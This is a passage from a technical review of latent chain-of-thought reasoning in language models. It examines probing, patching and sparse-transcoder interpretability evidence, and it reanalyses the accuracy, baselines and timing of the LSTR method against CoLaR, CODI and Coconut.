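The three-mode models also gained little from latent steps on arithmetic. Compared with direct answers, results ranged from a gain of 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2 to a loss of 2.4 points for CODI on Llama. In an earlier experiment with the same design, CODI on Llama had gained 4.9 points. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning in all four models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

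These results are consistent with the large losses from removing latent steps. A model that always had latent steps in training comes to depend on them, while one that also practised direct answers may learn another way to reach the answer. The three-mode test may also understate the value of latent reasoning, because training on three tasks at once made the latent mode worse, with CODI on Llama falling from 56.0% to 33.7%.

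### Does the model search?

Hao and colleagues based their claim that Coconut searches several paths at once partly on a probe. They stopped the model after one or two latent steps on a ProsQA problem, made it continue in words, and measured the probability it gave to each category it might name next. The probability was spread over several candidates at first and later concentrated on those that led to the answer, which looks like breadth-first search.

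Aswal and colleagues repeated the probe on their controls. The pause-token model showed the same pattern, although it has no loop to carry a search from one step to the next. In the mixed-stage model, which has the loop, the pattern reversed, and the probability of the right candidates fell with depth. The pattern therefore tracks the training stages more closely than the loop. Even in Coconut, most of the probability was on candidates that led to the answer, whereas a search in progress should also keep wrong candidates open.

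Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the category with the highest probability after the first latent step is the model's final answer. A model that has already chosen its answer would produce this result without searching during the latent steps. None of these tests rules out that the model searches while it reads the prompt.

Models trained from scratch may behave differently. The two-layer model of Zhu and colleagues, whose latent vectors resembled sums of reachable categories, had no pretraining on text. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) confirmed that models trained from scratch search ProsQA in parallel, while pretrained models fine-tuned for latent reasoning don't. Training can thus produce the superposition that the theorem describes, but apparently not in the kind of model that LSTR uses as its backbone.

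*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* looks for competing answers outside graph problems, on yes-or-no questions that need several facts. The researchers ran each question several times with random sampling and kept those that received both answers. At each latent step, they recorded the probability of the less likely answer. When they scored yes and no as completions of a fixed answer template, this probability was low from the first step. When they read the answer from the latent vector with a separate prompt, it stayed much higher and dropped only at the last step. The result depends on the method of reading and comes only from questions on which the model was already undecided. Holding two possible answers is also much simpler than searching a graph.

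### The scratchpad also appears without the loop

Aswal and colleagues applied the same controls to arithmetic. They projected the hidden states onto the vocabulary and counted how often the top tokens matched an intermediate result in the reference solution. Overall, the pause-token model's tokens matched more often than CODI's. Several controls also alternated between steps with and without results, a pattern other researchers had attributed to CODI's training. An untrained GPT-2 showed almost no matches, so the projection alone doesn't produce them.

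No model kept its results in the same order as the written steps for long. The match between each latent vector and the written step in the same position became much weaker at later steps.

If a pattern also appears in a model without the loop, such as the pause-token model, it can't be evidence that the loop produces the reasoning. CODI or Coconut could still use the numbers in its vectors, since two models can hold the same numbers and only one may use them. A researcher who finds a readable feature in LSTR needs the same kind of comparison, as well as an ablation.

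### Copying vectors between problems

In an earlier experiment that Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe, researchers applied activation patching to CODI on Llama, using three-step problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and each current member then recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The third of the six latent vectors held the 8, and the fifth held the 16.

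The researchers then replaced these vectors with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when the other problems had the same intermediate result and fell when they had a different one. Replacing the fifth vector also made the model more likely to give the answer implied by the new number, although it often kept its original answer because the prompt still supported it. This is the clearest evidence that a latent vector can work as a scratchpad, but it comes from 20 fixed templates, and the regular positions may not carry over to problems with other structures.

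Aswal and colleagues used a broader version of patching called causal tracing. They copy values from a run on one problem into a run on a partner problem with a different answer, and measure how far the output moves back towards that of the first run:

recovery = 1 − *D*(patched) / *D*(unpatched)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's answer probabilities match those of the first run and increases the more they differ. If *D* is 4 without the patch and 1 with it, recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restores the original output, and a negative recovery means it moves the output further from the original.

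On ProsQA, copying the prompt positions restored the output, while copying the latent positions had no effect. On arithmetic, copying single latent positions had small effects, but copying all of them gave the strongest recovery in Coconut, CODI and the mixed-stage model. The mixed-stage model performs better without its latent vectors, even though they strongly affect the answer when present.

### A few directions carry most of the influence

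A latent vector in GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates. To find out which part of it matters, Aswal and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each latent vector, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. They collected these gradients over many problems and kept the smallest set of directions that accounted for 95% of their total squared size. If the columns of *B* are these directions, *BB*ᵀ*h* is the part of the latent vector *h* that lies along them, and the intervention is

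*h* ← *h* + (α − 1)*BB*ᵀ*h*

An α of 0 removes this part, an α of 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and an α of 10 makes the part ten times as large. As a control, the researchers did the same with an equal number of random directions.

On arithmetic, removing the selected directions lowered accuracy in every model, while removing random ones had almost no effect. On ProsQA, removing the selected directions did not lower accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed many answers in Coconut and the pause-token model, far more than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model's use of latent vectors is a matter of degree, and that a vector may influence the model even when the model doesn't need it.

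The arithmetic result supports this better than the ProsQA result does. Aswal and colleagues amplified the directions by up to 100 times, which produces vectors that would never occur in ordinary use. They acknowledge that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range. Their method also identifies the directions in which a vector is sensitive without showing what those directions mean.

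On ProsQA, each latent vector in Coconut and CODI is nearly a copy of the one before, but on arithmetic the vectors change from step to step, as one would expect if they carried different parts of a calculation.

Some latent steps also affect the answer more than others. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set one latent vector at a time to zero. On arithmetic, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models, and the effect often peaked at a middle step. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The paper also measured how zeroing one step changed the answer probabilities at each later step. Written steps mainly affected the next step, but early latent steps often directly affected much later ones, so a reader can't assume that each vector builds on the one just before it.

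### Why researchers reach opposite conclusions

Two papers disagree about what latent vectors contain, though their measurements differ less than their conclusions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, call the vectors uninterpretable placeholders. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, call them faithful encodings of the reasoning steps and describe the early ones as causal hubs.

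Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five Coconut steps, then swapped the latent vectors between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Only 8% to 23% of answers changed, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written reasoning instead changed 53% to 75% of answers.

Chang and colleagues tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Removing all the latent vectors changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Replacing a whole latent trajectory with one from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, whereas doing the same with written reasoning changed 95%. These results are consistent with the other paper's.

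The main evidence for causal hubs comes from a different test, in which Chang and colleagues made small, deliberate changes to an early vector and flipped up to 24.1% of answers. The most effective change followed the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely, so the researchers used the answer to choose the edit. The test shows that an early vector is a good place to steer the model from, but not that the vector normally holds a plan. Chang and colleagues also trained a linear map that predicts the hidden states of written steps from latent vectors. However, they report no control without the loop, and Aswal and colleagues' results suggest that such a control might do well too.

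The choice of tasks in Zhang and colleagues' exchange experiment favours the opposite conclusion, that models don't use their latent steps. They trained the models on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent steps aren't needed, and tested them on exam questions that depend heavily on recalled knowledge. These conditions put little pressure on a model to learn to use latent steps. We therefore can't infer from the result whether CODI ignores its vectors in arithmetic, where replacing them with averages lowers the score by 25 points or more.

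Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. When they trained a model on exam questions with option C correct 75% of the time, C went from about 30% of its wrong answers to about 70%. A model trained on written reasoning might learn the same bias from the same data. The experiment shows that Coconut doesn't prevent shortcuts, but without that comparison we can't tell whether latent steps cause them.

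In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, zeroing a latent step changed fewer answers in models with stronger backbones, perhaps because these models can solve more of the short problems directly from the prompt. They might depend on latent steps for harder problems, but these experiments mostly use problems that a small model can learn. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the latent vectors in Coconut and CODI may be readable only because both methods learn from written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, with less language to imitate, could be much harder to read.

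## What is a sparse transcoder?

Vocabulary projection can only find contents of a vector that resemble a word. Researchers who study ordinary language models also use a more flexible method. They train a small network to reproduce a model's internal vectors by adding up a few components from a list of thousands, and then work out what each component stands for. A sparse transcoder is one such network. Researchers developed it to examine already trained models, and most evidence about its strengths and weaknesses comes from that use, whereas LSTR builds a transcoder into the model.

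### Why single neurons are hard to read

Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. An MLP consists of neurons, and in the simplest design each neuron has two vectors. The first determines how strongly an input activates the neuron, and the neuron adds the second to the output in proportion to that activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate on unrelated things, which makes it hard for researchers to interpret an MLP one neuron at a time.

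The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. This does little harm as long as the concepts that share a neuron rarely occur together. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced such sharing on purpose. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Then they trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse MLPs. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for most of the activity of each neuron in the smaller MLP. One neuron in the smaller MLP combined the roles of a sparse neuron that promotes body parts after "own" and others that promote verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

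A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo this compression. It has many more features than the vector has coordinates, so each feature can specialise. Only a few features can be active on any one token, so a person trying to understand that token has few to look at.

### Two networks with almost the same equations

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from itself. A sparse transcoder receives the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output.

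| | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a hidden vector *h* | *x*, the input of an MLP |
| Feature activations | *z* = TopK(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) | *z* = TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) |
| Output | *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂ | *ŷ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂ |
| Training minimises | ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² | ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² |

Row *i* of *W*₁ is the encoder vector of feature *i*, which determines when the feature activates. Column *i* of *W*₂ is its decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the output. Suppose an MLP's input vector represents 200 and 3, and its output vector represents 600. An autoencoder trained on the outputs might have a feature for 600, but a transcoder has to connect the 600 to whatever in the input led to it.

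TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, activations of 4.1, 0.3, 2.5 and −1.0 become 4.1, 0, 2.5 and 0. Earlier dictionaries set only negative activations to zero and were trained with a loss penalty proportional to the sum of all activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) points out that this penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, and that researchers have to tune it to get the number of active features they want. TopK sets that number directly, and in the paper's experiments it gave more accurate reconstructions at the same sparsity.

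Doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves its contribution unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) explains that the standard training recipe removes this ambiguity by keeping every decoder vector at length 1. A feature with an activation of 3 then adds a vector of length 3, and Top-k selection picks the features with the largest contributions.

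In top-k selection, a feature outside the top *k* contributes nothing to the output, so the training step doesn't adjust it, and it may never become active again. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. To reduce this, they started each feature's encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and added a second loss that trains dead features to predict the error left by the active ones. With these changes, only 7% of features were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features.

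The standard measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² / E‖*y* − *ȳ*‖²

Here *y* is the true output, *ȳ* is its mean over many tokens, and E is an average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means the prediction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the mean.

### Tracing a computation through an MLP

Other researchers had suggested transcoders before, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to study them in detail. They wanted to trace how features in one layer activate features in a later one. With autoencoders, an experimenter can measure this for a particular sentence, but the result may not hold for others, because the effect passes through MLPs whose response depends on the rest of the input. If transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct contribution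 of feature *i* to feature *j* in a later layer is

*zᵢ* × (*dᵢ* · *eⱼ*)

where *dᵢ* is the decoder vector of feature *i* and *eⱼ* is the encoder vector of feature *j*. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. Only the activation *zᵢ* changes.

The same calculation works with token embeddings in place of *dᵢ*. For one early feature in GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the highest scores included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably activates on Eastern European surnames. For another feature, Dunefsky and colleagues combined such clues to guess that it activates on semicolons between academic citations, without looking at any text that activated it. Its strongest examples later confirmed the guess.

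They also compared transcoders with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. In one MLP of GPT-2 Small, they kept only the features, or only the neurons, whose activations varied most across such prompts. A handful of transcoder features preserved most of the model's ability, while matching that took many more neurons. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't quite match the original MLP.

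Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether people can understand the features by rating 50 from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. With samples this small, the two methods' features are about equally understandable.

### Automated scoring and the skip connection

Rating features by hand is too slow for dictionaries with thousands of them, so *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses a language model. The model reads 40 short passages in which a feature is active, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes an explanation of the feature. A scoring model then uses the explanation to make predictions about new passages, half of which activate the feature. The detection score measures how well it identifies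 the passages that activate the feature, and the fuzzing score measures how well it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. Guessing would give about 50% on either. A third score, simulation, measures how well it predicts the activation strength at each token.

The table gives results, in percent, for dictionaries with 32 active features. The last column shows how much the language model's prediction error rises when the dictionary's output replaces the original MLP output.

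| Model | Dictionary | Detection | Fuzzing | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | autoencoder | 70.2 | 74.6 | 1.10 |
| Pythia 160M | transcoder | 78.7 | 85.4 | 1.23 |
| Pythia 160M | skip transcoder | 80.9 | 86.4 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 71.7 | 77.2 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | skip transcoder | 79.4 | 85.7 | 1.00 |

The plain transcoder's features were easier to explain, but it was a slightly worse substitute for the MLP than the autoencoder was. With 64 active features the gap was larger, at 1.46% against 0.79%. Paulo and colleagues closed it by adding a linear skip connection, a matrix *S* that maps the input straight to the output:

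*ŷ* = *W*₂ TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *Sx* + *b*₂

In a transcoder with *k* = 32 and vectors of 768 coordinates, a change in the input can move the output along at most 32 directions as long as the same 32 features stay active. The original MLP has many more neurons active at once and can respond along many more directions. The matrix *S* isn't subject to the limit of 32, so it can supply the part of the response that is the same linear function for every input, leaving the features to model the rest.

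Paulo and colleagues report that the skip connection doesn't make the transcoder less interpretable, but their scores rate only the features, not how much of the output passes through *S*, which has no features to explain. A skip transcoder's features could all be clear even if much of its output came through *S*. LSTR's transcoder also has a skip connection.

Automated scores also measure when a feature activates, not how it affects the answer. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that earlier researchers obtained plausible explanations even for dictionaries trained on language models with random weights.

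### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary model, so a dictionary can't be compared with them. Korznikov and colleagues know the correct features of their story model, because the output of each sparse MLP is exactly the sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, and gave each one the correct number of features and the correct *k*.

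The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01 and the autoencoder's was 0.038. The researchers then matched each of the 8,192 true output vectors to the most similar decoder vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. This is a little surprising, since only the autoencoder receives the vector it has to produce as input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can split up the output in any convenient way, while a transcoder also has to capture how the output depends on the input.

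The transcoder had an advantage because its equations had the same form as those of the MLP it imitated, but it also beat the autoencoder with *k* set to 4 or 16 and with other selection rules. This is good evidence that transcoders are better than autoencoders at finding features that exist. However, a transcoder with the right size and sparsity still averaged only 0.709 on a tiny model, and nobody knows the right settings for larger models.

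### What dictionaries miss or distort

Sparse dictionaries leave out part of what they are meant to explain. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on Qwen3-8B and let each feature contribute to later layers as well as its own. The transcoders left about 27% of the variance unexplained. With ten active features per layer, the unexplained share was over 40% in some middle layers.

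Even a small reconstruction error can make a model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one layer of GPT-4 with their largest autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the hidden state to zero.

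The features a dictionary does capture may not match human categories. In larger dictionaries, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, such as separate features for words that start with a capital "L" and a small "l". This is usually harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more misleading effect. In one autoencoder, a feature seemed to activate on words starting with "S" but stayed off for "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and its decoder vector included some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that part of the vector eliminated the "short" feature's effect on whether the model named the right first letter.

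Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and sparsity causes it. Every occurrence of "short" starts with "S", so two separate features would always be active together on that word. If the "short" feature also represents "starts with S", the dictionary can reconstruct the vector just as well with one active feature. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released, and Paulo and colleagues found about as much in transcoders. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that its concept is absent.

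Dictionaries also change when researchers retrain them. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data with different random starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features had a close match in the other autoencoder. Features without a match were often easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's vectors rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

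Gerasimov and colleagues give a less discouraging account of this instability. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others, though their test was more lenient because it compared only decoder vectors. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature. As a group, though, these unstable features covered nearly the same directions in each run. Some individual features may therefore be arbitrary ways of dividing up a real region.

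### The right output by a different route

A transcoder may also predict an MLP's output well without computing it the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this concern to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. One way to test for this is to compare the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A function's Jacobian is a table showing how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. If the transcoder works like the MLP, small changes to the input should affect both outputs in the same way.

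*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) made this comparison on Gemma 3 4B and found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the two Jacobians have the same pattern. Nearly all of the similarity came from what the paper calls neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of a single neuron in the MLP. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own. Across 13 published transcoders, neuron features often made up more than half of the activity in late layers.

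The other features also looked doubtful because they were less likely to reappear in a second training run, and in Top-k transcoders many stayed close to their random starting directions. With a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 30% reappeared in a second run, but with a million features only about 2% did.

These results also weaken the original case against neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the output. This matched the original model's predictions better than using transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, and only its weaker ones were more mixed. Transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases, but the researchers aren't sure that the original model represents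 such features.

Transcoder features may still help explain a model. Jacobians only describe the effects of very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether larger interventions affect a transcoder and the MLP in the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the neuron features associated with addition cut accuracy on addition problems from 94.3% to 30.6%. One proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's during training, so that the transcoder has to match how the MLP's outputs respond to small input changes as well as the outputs themselves.

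### When the transcoder is the layer

LSTR's transcoder computes the next latent vector itself instead of imitating an existing MLP, so there is no original whose method it might fail to reproduce. When an experimenter switches off a feature, the change affects the model's own computation rather than an imperfect copy of it. If the transcoder misses its training target, the model may be less accurate, but the features still describe what the transcoder computed.

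Korznikov and colleagues' story model shows that building sparsity into a model can make its parts easier to understand. On an automated test similar to detection, where guessing scores 0.5, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with equally good predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" at least 95% of its original probability. Reversing and amplifying one neuron associated with hunger made "eat" much less likely. But this model learned its sparse layers from scratch on very simple text, while LSTR attaches a transcoder to a language model that already has ordinary dense layers.

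A transcoder that is part of the model can still have several of the other problems. Its features can die or respond to several unrelated things. A second training run may produce different features, and although each set would be real for its own model, researchers might have to interpret the features again for every new version. The limit of *k* active features also still encourages absorption. If a feature for "multiply by 3" absorbs the general idea of multiplication, an inactive "multiplication" feature doesn't show that the model isn't multiplying. A high automated score wouldn't rule this out, since a small random sample of passages would rarely include the exceptions.

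The features also cover only part of the computation. A skip path can carry information around them, and the backbone's layers, which produce the transcoder's input and process its output, remain dense.

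## How accurate and how fast is reasoning through a sparse transcoder?

LSTR keeps CoLaR's merged-token targets but replaces CoLaR's latent head with a skip transcoder. From the backbone's hidden state *h*ₜ, the transcoder computes the next latent vector as

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *Sh*ₜ + *W*₂*z*ₜ + *b*₂, with *z*ₜ = TopK(ReLU(*W*₁(*h*ₜ − μ) + *b*₁))

The term *Sh*ₜ is the skip path and *W*₂*z*ₜ is the sparse path. ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and μ is the average hidden state over the training data. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the dictionary has 32,768 features, 16 for each of the hidden state's 2,048 coordinates, and at most 128 can be active in one latent step.

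The main training loss is the fraction of variance in the merged target that the predicted vector leaves unexplained. A second term trains the skip path to predict the target without help from the features, and a third revives dead features. The backbone is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its original weights stay fixed while training adjusts the transcoder and small added matrices called LoRA adapters.

### Accuracy on grade-school problems

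Wang and colleagues train on GSM8K-Aug and test on its 1,319 test problems and three other sets. GSM-Hard puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, while SVAMP and MultiArith are simpler. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of written tokens or latent steps.

| Method | GSM8K-Aug accuracy | GSM8K-Aug length | Accuracy over four sets | Length over four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
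| Written chain-of-thought | 49.4 | 25.6 | 53.6 | 21.4 |
| CoLaR, *r* = 2 | 40.1 | 12.7 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| LSTR, *r* = 2 | 40.2 | 13.2 | 48.4 | 11.4 |
| CoLaR, *r* = 5 | 26.8 | 5.6 | 41.7 | 4.6 |
| LSTR, *r* = 5 | 29.5 | 5.7 | 43.3 | 4.7 |

At *r* = 2, LSTR and CoLaR are about equally accurate. This is the most useful result in the table because it suggests that limiting each step to 128 features barely reduces accuracy compared with a dense method trained on the same targets. Wang and colleagues write that LSTR also needs slightly fewer steps than CoLaR here, but in their figures it needs more. Most of the difference comes from GSM-Hard, where LSTR takes 18.5 steps and CoLaR takes 14.0.

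At *r* = 5, LSTR is ahead on all four sets, by 0.4 to 2.7 points. The largest lead, on GSM8K-Aug, is about 36 problems. Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of ±0.32 points for LSTR's score, based on five runs with different random seeds. But LSTR's average trajectory length is the same in all five runs to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if each run had trained a new model. The interval therefore seems to cover only the randomness in picking answer tokens. With 1,319 test problems, the choice of problems alone adds an uncertainty of about ±2.5 points to a score near 30%, and a second training run could shift the score further. The lead at *r* = 5 may be real, but it needs to be replicated.

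### How strong are the baselines?

Wang and colleagues' results for written reasoning and for all the dense methods they compare are identical to those in Tan and colleagues' CoLaR paper, down to the last digit of the confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues say they implemented the baselines with CoLaR's public code, but new training runs on different hardware would be very unlikely to reproduce every digit, so the numbers almost certainly come from the earlier paper.

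Several of these numbers are far below what other groups measured with the same backbone and dataset. The table gives percent accuracy on the GSM8K test problems. Gradual removal, the method of Deng, Choi and Shieber, uses no latent steps.

| Method | Tan and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Dilgren and Wiegreffe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 49.4 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| CODI | 13.3 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
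| Coconut | 23.1 | 45.3 | 35.7 |
| Gradual removal | 19.8 | 19.0 | not tested |
| Direct answer | not tested | 30.9 | 30.1 |

The 13.3% for CODI is less than half of what the same backbone scores elsewhere with no reasoning. The higher published figure for CODI, 55.6%, is well supported, since *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) got the same score when it tested the model that CODI's developers released.

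Coconut's true accuracy is less certain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think they got a lower score than Shen and colleagues because their training settings differed, and *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) lists 33.2% for Coconut. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* notes that reproductions of a single baseline in this field can differ by up to nine points, but the gap for CODI is over 40.

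The experimental setups differ in several ways that could explain the low scores, and no experiment has separated their effects:

- Tan and colleagues' own version of CODI may differ from the original in some important detail.
- They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every method. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used 0.0008 for CODI, and 0.00005 for Coconut and written reasoning.
- They trained only LoRA adapters, whereas the recipe for Coconut in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* updates all the weights. This can't explain the CODI result by itself, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained CODI with adapters of the same size.
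- They stopped training after 50 passes through the data or 12 hours, whichever came first. Coconut and CODI train more slowly than CoLaR, so they get through less data in 12 hours.
- They picked output tokens at temperature 1, a setting at which the model fairly often chooses a token other than the most likely one. Shen and colleagues used 0.1 for written reasoning, which makes such choices rare.

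The temperature may affect written reasoning more than latent reasoning, because a written solution of 25 tokens gives the model 25 chances to pick a wrong digit or operator, while LSTR picks tokens only when it writes the answer. If so, a lower temperature would widen the gap between LSTR and written reasoning.

Li and colleagues got a result similar to CoLaR's score of 40.1%, the score that matters most for judging LSTR. The score for the version of CoLaR trained with the ordinary negative log-likelihood is harder to reproduce. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports 23.3% using the official code, while Tan and colleagues had reported 32.3%.

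Even the comparison with CoLaR isn't fully controlled. Tan and colleagues trained on eight A100 processors and Wang and colleagues on two newer ones, so the same 12-hour limit could allow different amounts of training. If the limit ended LSTR's training too early, its scores would be lower than the method can achieve.

LSTR is therefore about as accurate as CoLaR, but these results don't show that it matches the best dense methods. CODI scores 56.0%, almost 16 points above LSTR's 40.2%, and takes six latent steps where LSTR takes about 13. Part of the accuracy gap probably comes from the training setup, since written reasoning also scored ten points lower in Tan and colleagues' experiments than in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's. We can adjust roughly for this difference by dividing each method's score by that of written reasoning in the same comparison, which gives 81% for LSTR and 94% for CODI.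 Nobody has yet trained LSTR with the settings that work well for CODI, or put a sparse transcoder into CODI.

### Harder problems and larger backbones

Wang and colleagues also train LSTR on the harder problems of MATH, with two larger backbones and *r* = 2.

| Backbone | Method | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | written | 35.2 | 198 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | CoLaR | 16.5 | 81 |
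| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LSTR | 15.9 | 73 |
| "Llama-3.2-8B-Instruct" | written | 24.1 | 200 |
| "Llama-3.2-8B-Instruct" | CoLaR | 8.0 | 85 |
| "Llama-3.2-8B-Instruct" | LSTR | 10.9 | 83 |

The second backbone's name is probably a mistake for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, since the text-only models in the Llama 3.2 series have 1 or 3 billion parameters.

LSTR is slightly behind CoLaR on one backbone and ahead on the other. On both, it keeps only about 45% of the accuracy of written reasoning, compared with 90% on the four grade-school sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method scales to larger models, and it does run on them and shorten the reasoning by more than half. But the larger models were tested on harder problems, so the experiment can't separate the effects of model size and difficulty. Testing the 1-billion-parameter LSTR model on MATH, or the larger ones on GSM8K, would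 help separate them.

The written baselines are also weak. DeepSeek trained its distilled models to reason at length before answering, but the written solutions in this comparison average only about 200 tokens, so the 35.2% doesn't measure how well this backbone can do when it reasons as usual.

The Llama baseline of 24.1% looks low too. Tan and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama on a 500-problem subset of MATH, and it scored 54.6% with written solutions of about 168 tokens. CoLaR scored 45.8% on that subset before any reinforcement learning, compared with 8.0% in Wang and colleagues' table. Even a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 28.6% on the subset with written reasoning. The same small model had scored only 9.7% on the full test set in Tan and colleagues' main MATH experiment, so the experimental setup can change a MATH score by a factor of three. LSTR's absolute scores on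 MATH are therefore weak evidence of how well a sparse method could do, and the gap to written reasoning could be larger with a well-trained baseline.

### Time and memory

Wang and colleagues timed the three methods on one graphics processor, solving one GSM8K-Aug problem at a time. The last column is the average number of steps multiplied by the time per step. The researchers report this figure for written reasoning and LSTR but not for CoLaR, for which the same calculation gives about 114 milliseconds.

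| Method | Steps | Time per step | Peak memory | Time for the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 25.6 | 9.26 ms | 5.14 GB | 237.1 ms |
| CoLaR, *r* = 2 | 12.7 | 8.98 ms | 5.21 GB | 114.0 ms |
| LSTR, *r* = 2 | 13.18 | 10.66 ms | 5.66 GB | 140.5 ms |

LSTR cuts reasoning time by 41% compared with written reasoning, but its accuracy is 9 points lower. It takes 23% longer than CoLaR for the same accuracy, so indexed features slow reasoning modestly. These times exclude reading the question and writing the answer, which all three methods must do, so the percentage saving for a whole response is smaller.

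A latent step in LSTR takes 1.68 milliseconds longer than one in CoLaR. Wang and colleagues attribute 1.02 milliseconds of this to the transcoder and don't explain the rest. The transcoder adds 138 million parameters, more than a tenth of the backbone's size. Almost all of them are in *W*₁ and *W*₂, which have about 67 million each. At 16 bits each, the added parameters take up about 0.28 GB, while peak memory is 0.45 GB higher than CoLaR's. Wang and colleagues point out that shorter trajectories leave fewer keys and values to store, but on these short problems that saves far less memory than the transcoder adds.

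Because an LSTR step takes longer than writing a token, each step must replace at least 1.15 written tokens on average to save time. At *r* = 1, if the time per step and the length of the solution stayed the same, LSTR would take about 273 milliseconds, longer than written reasoning.

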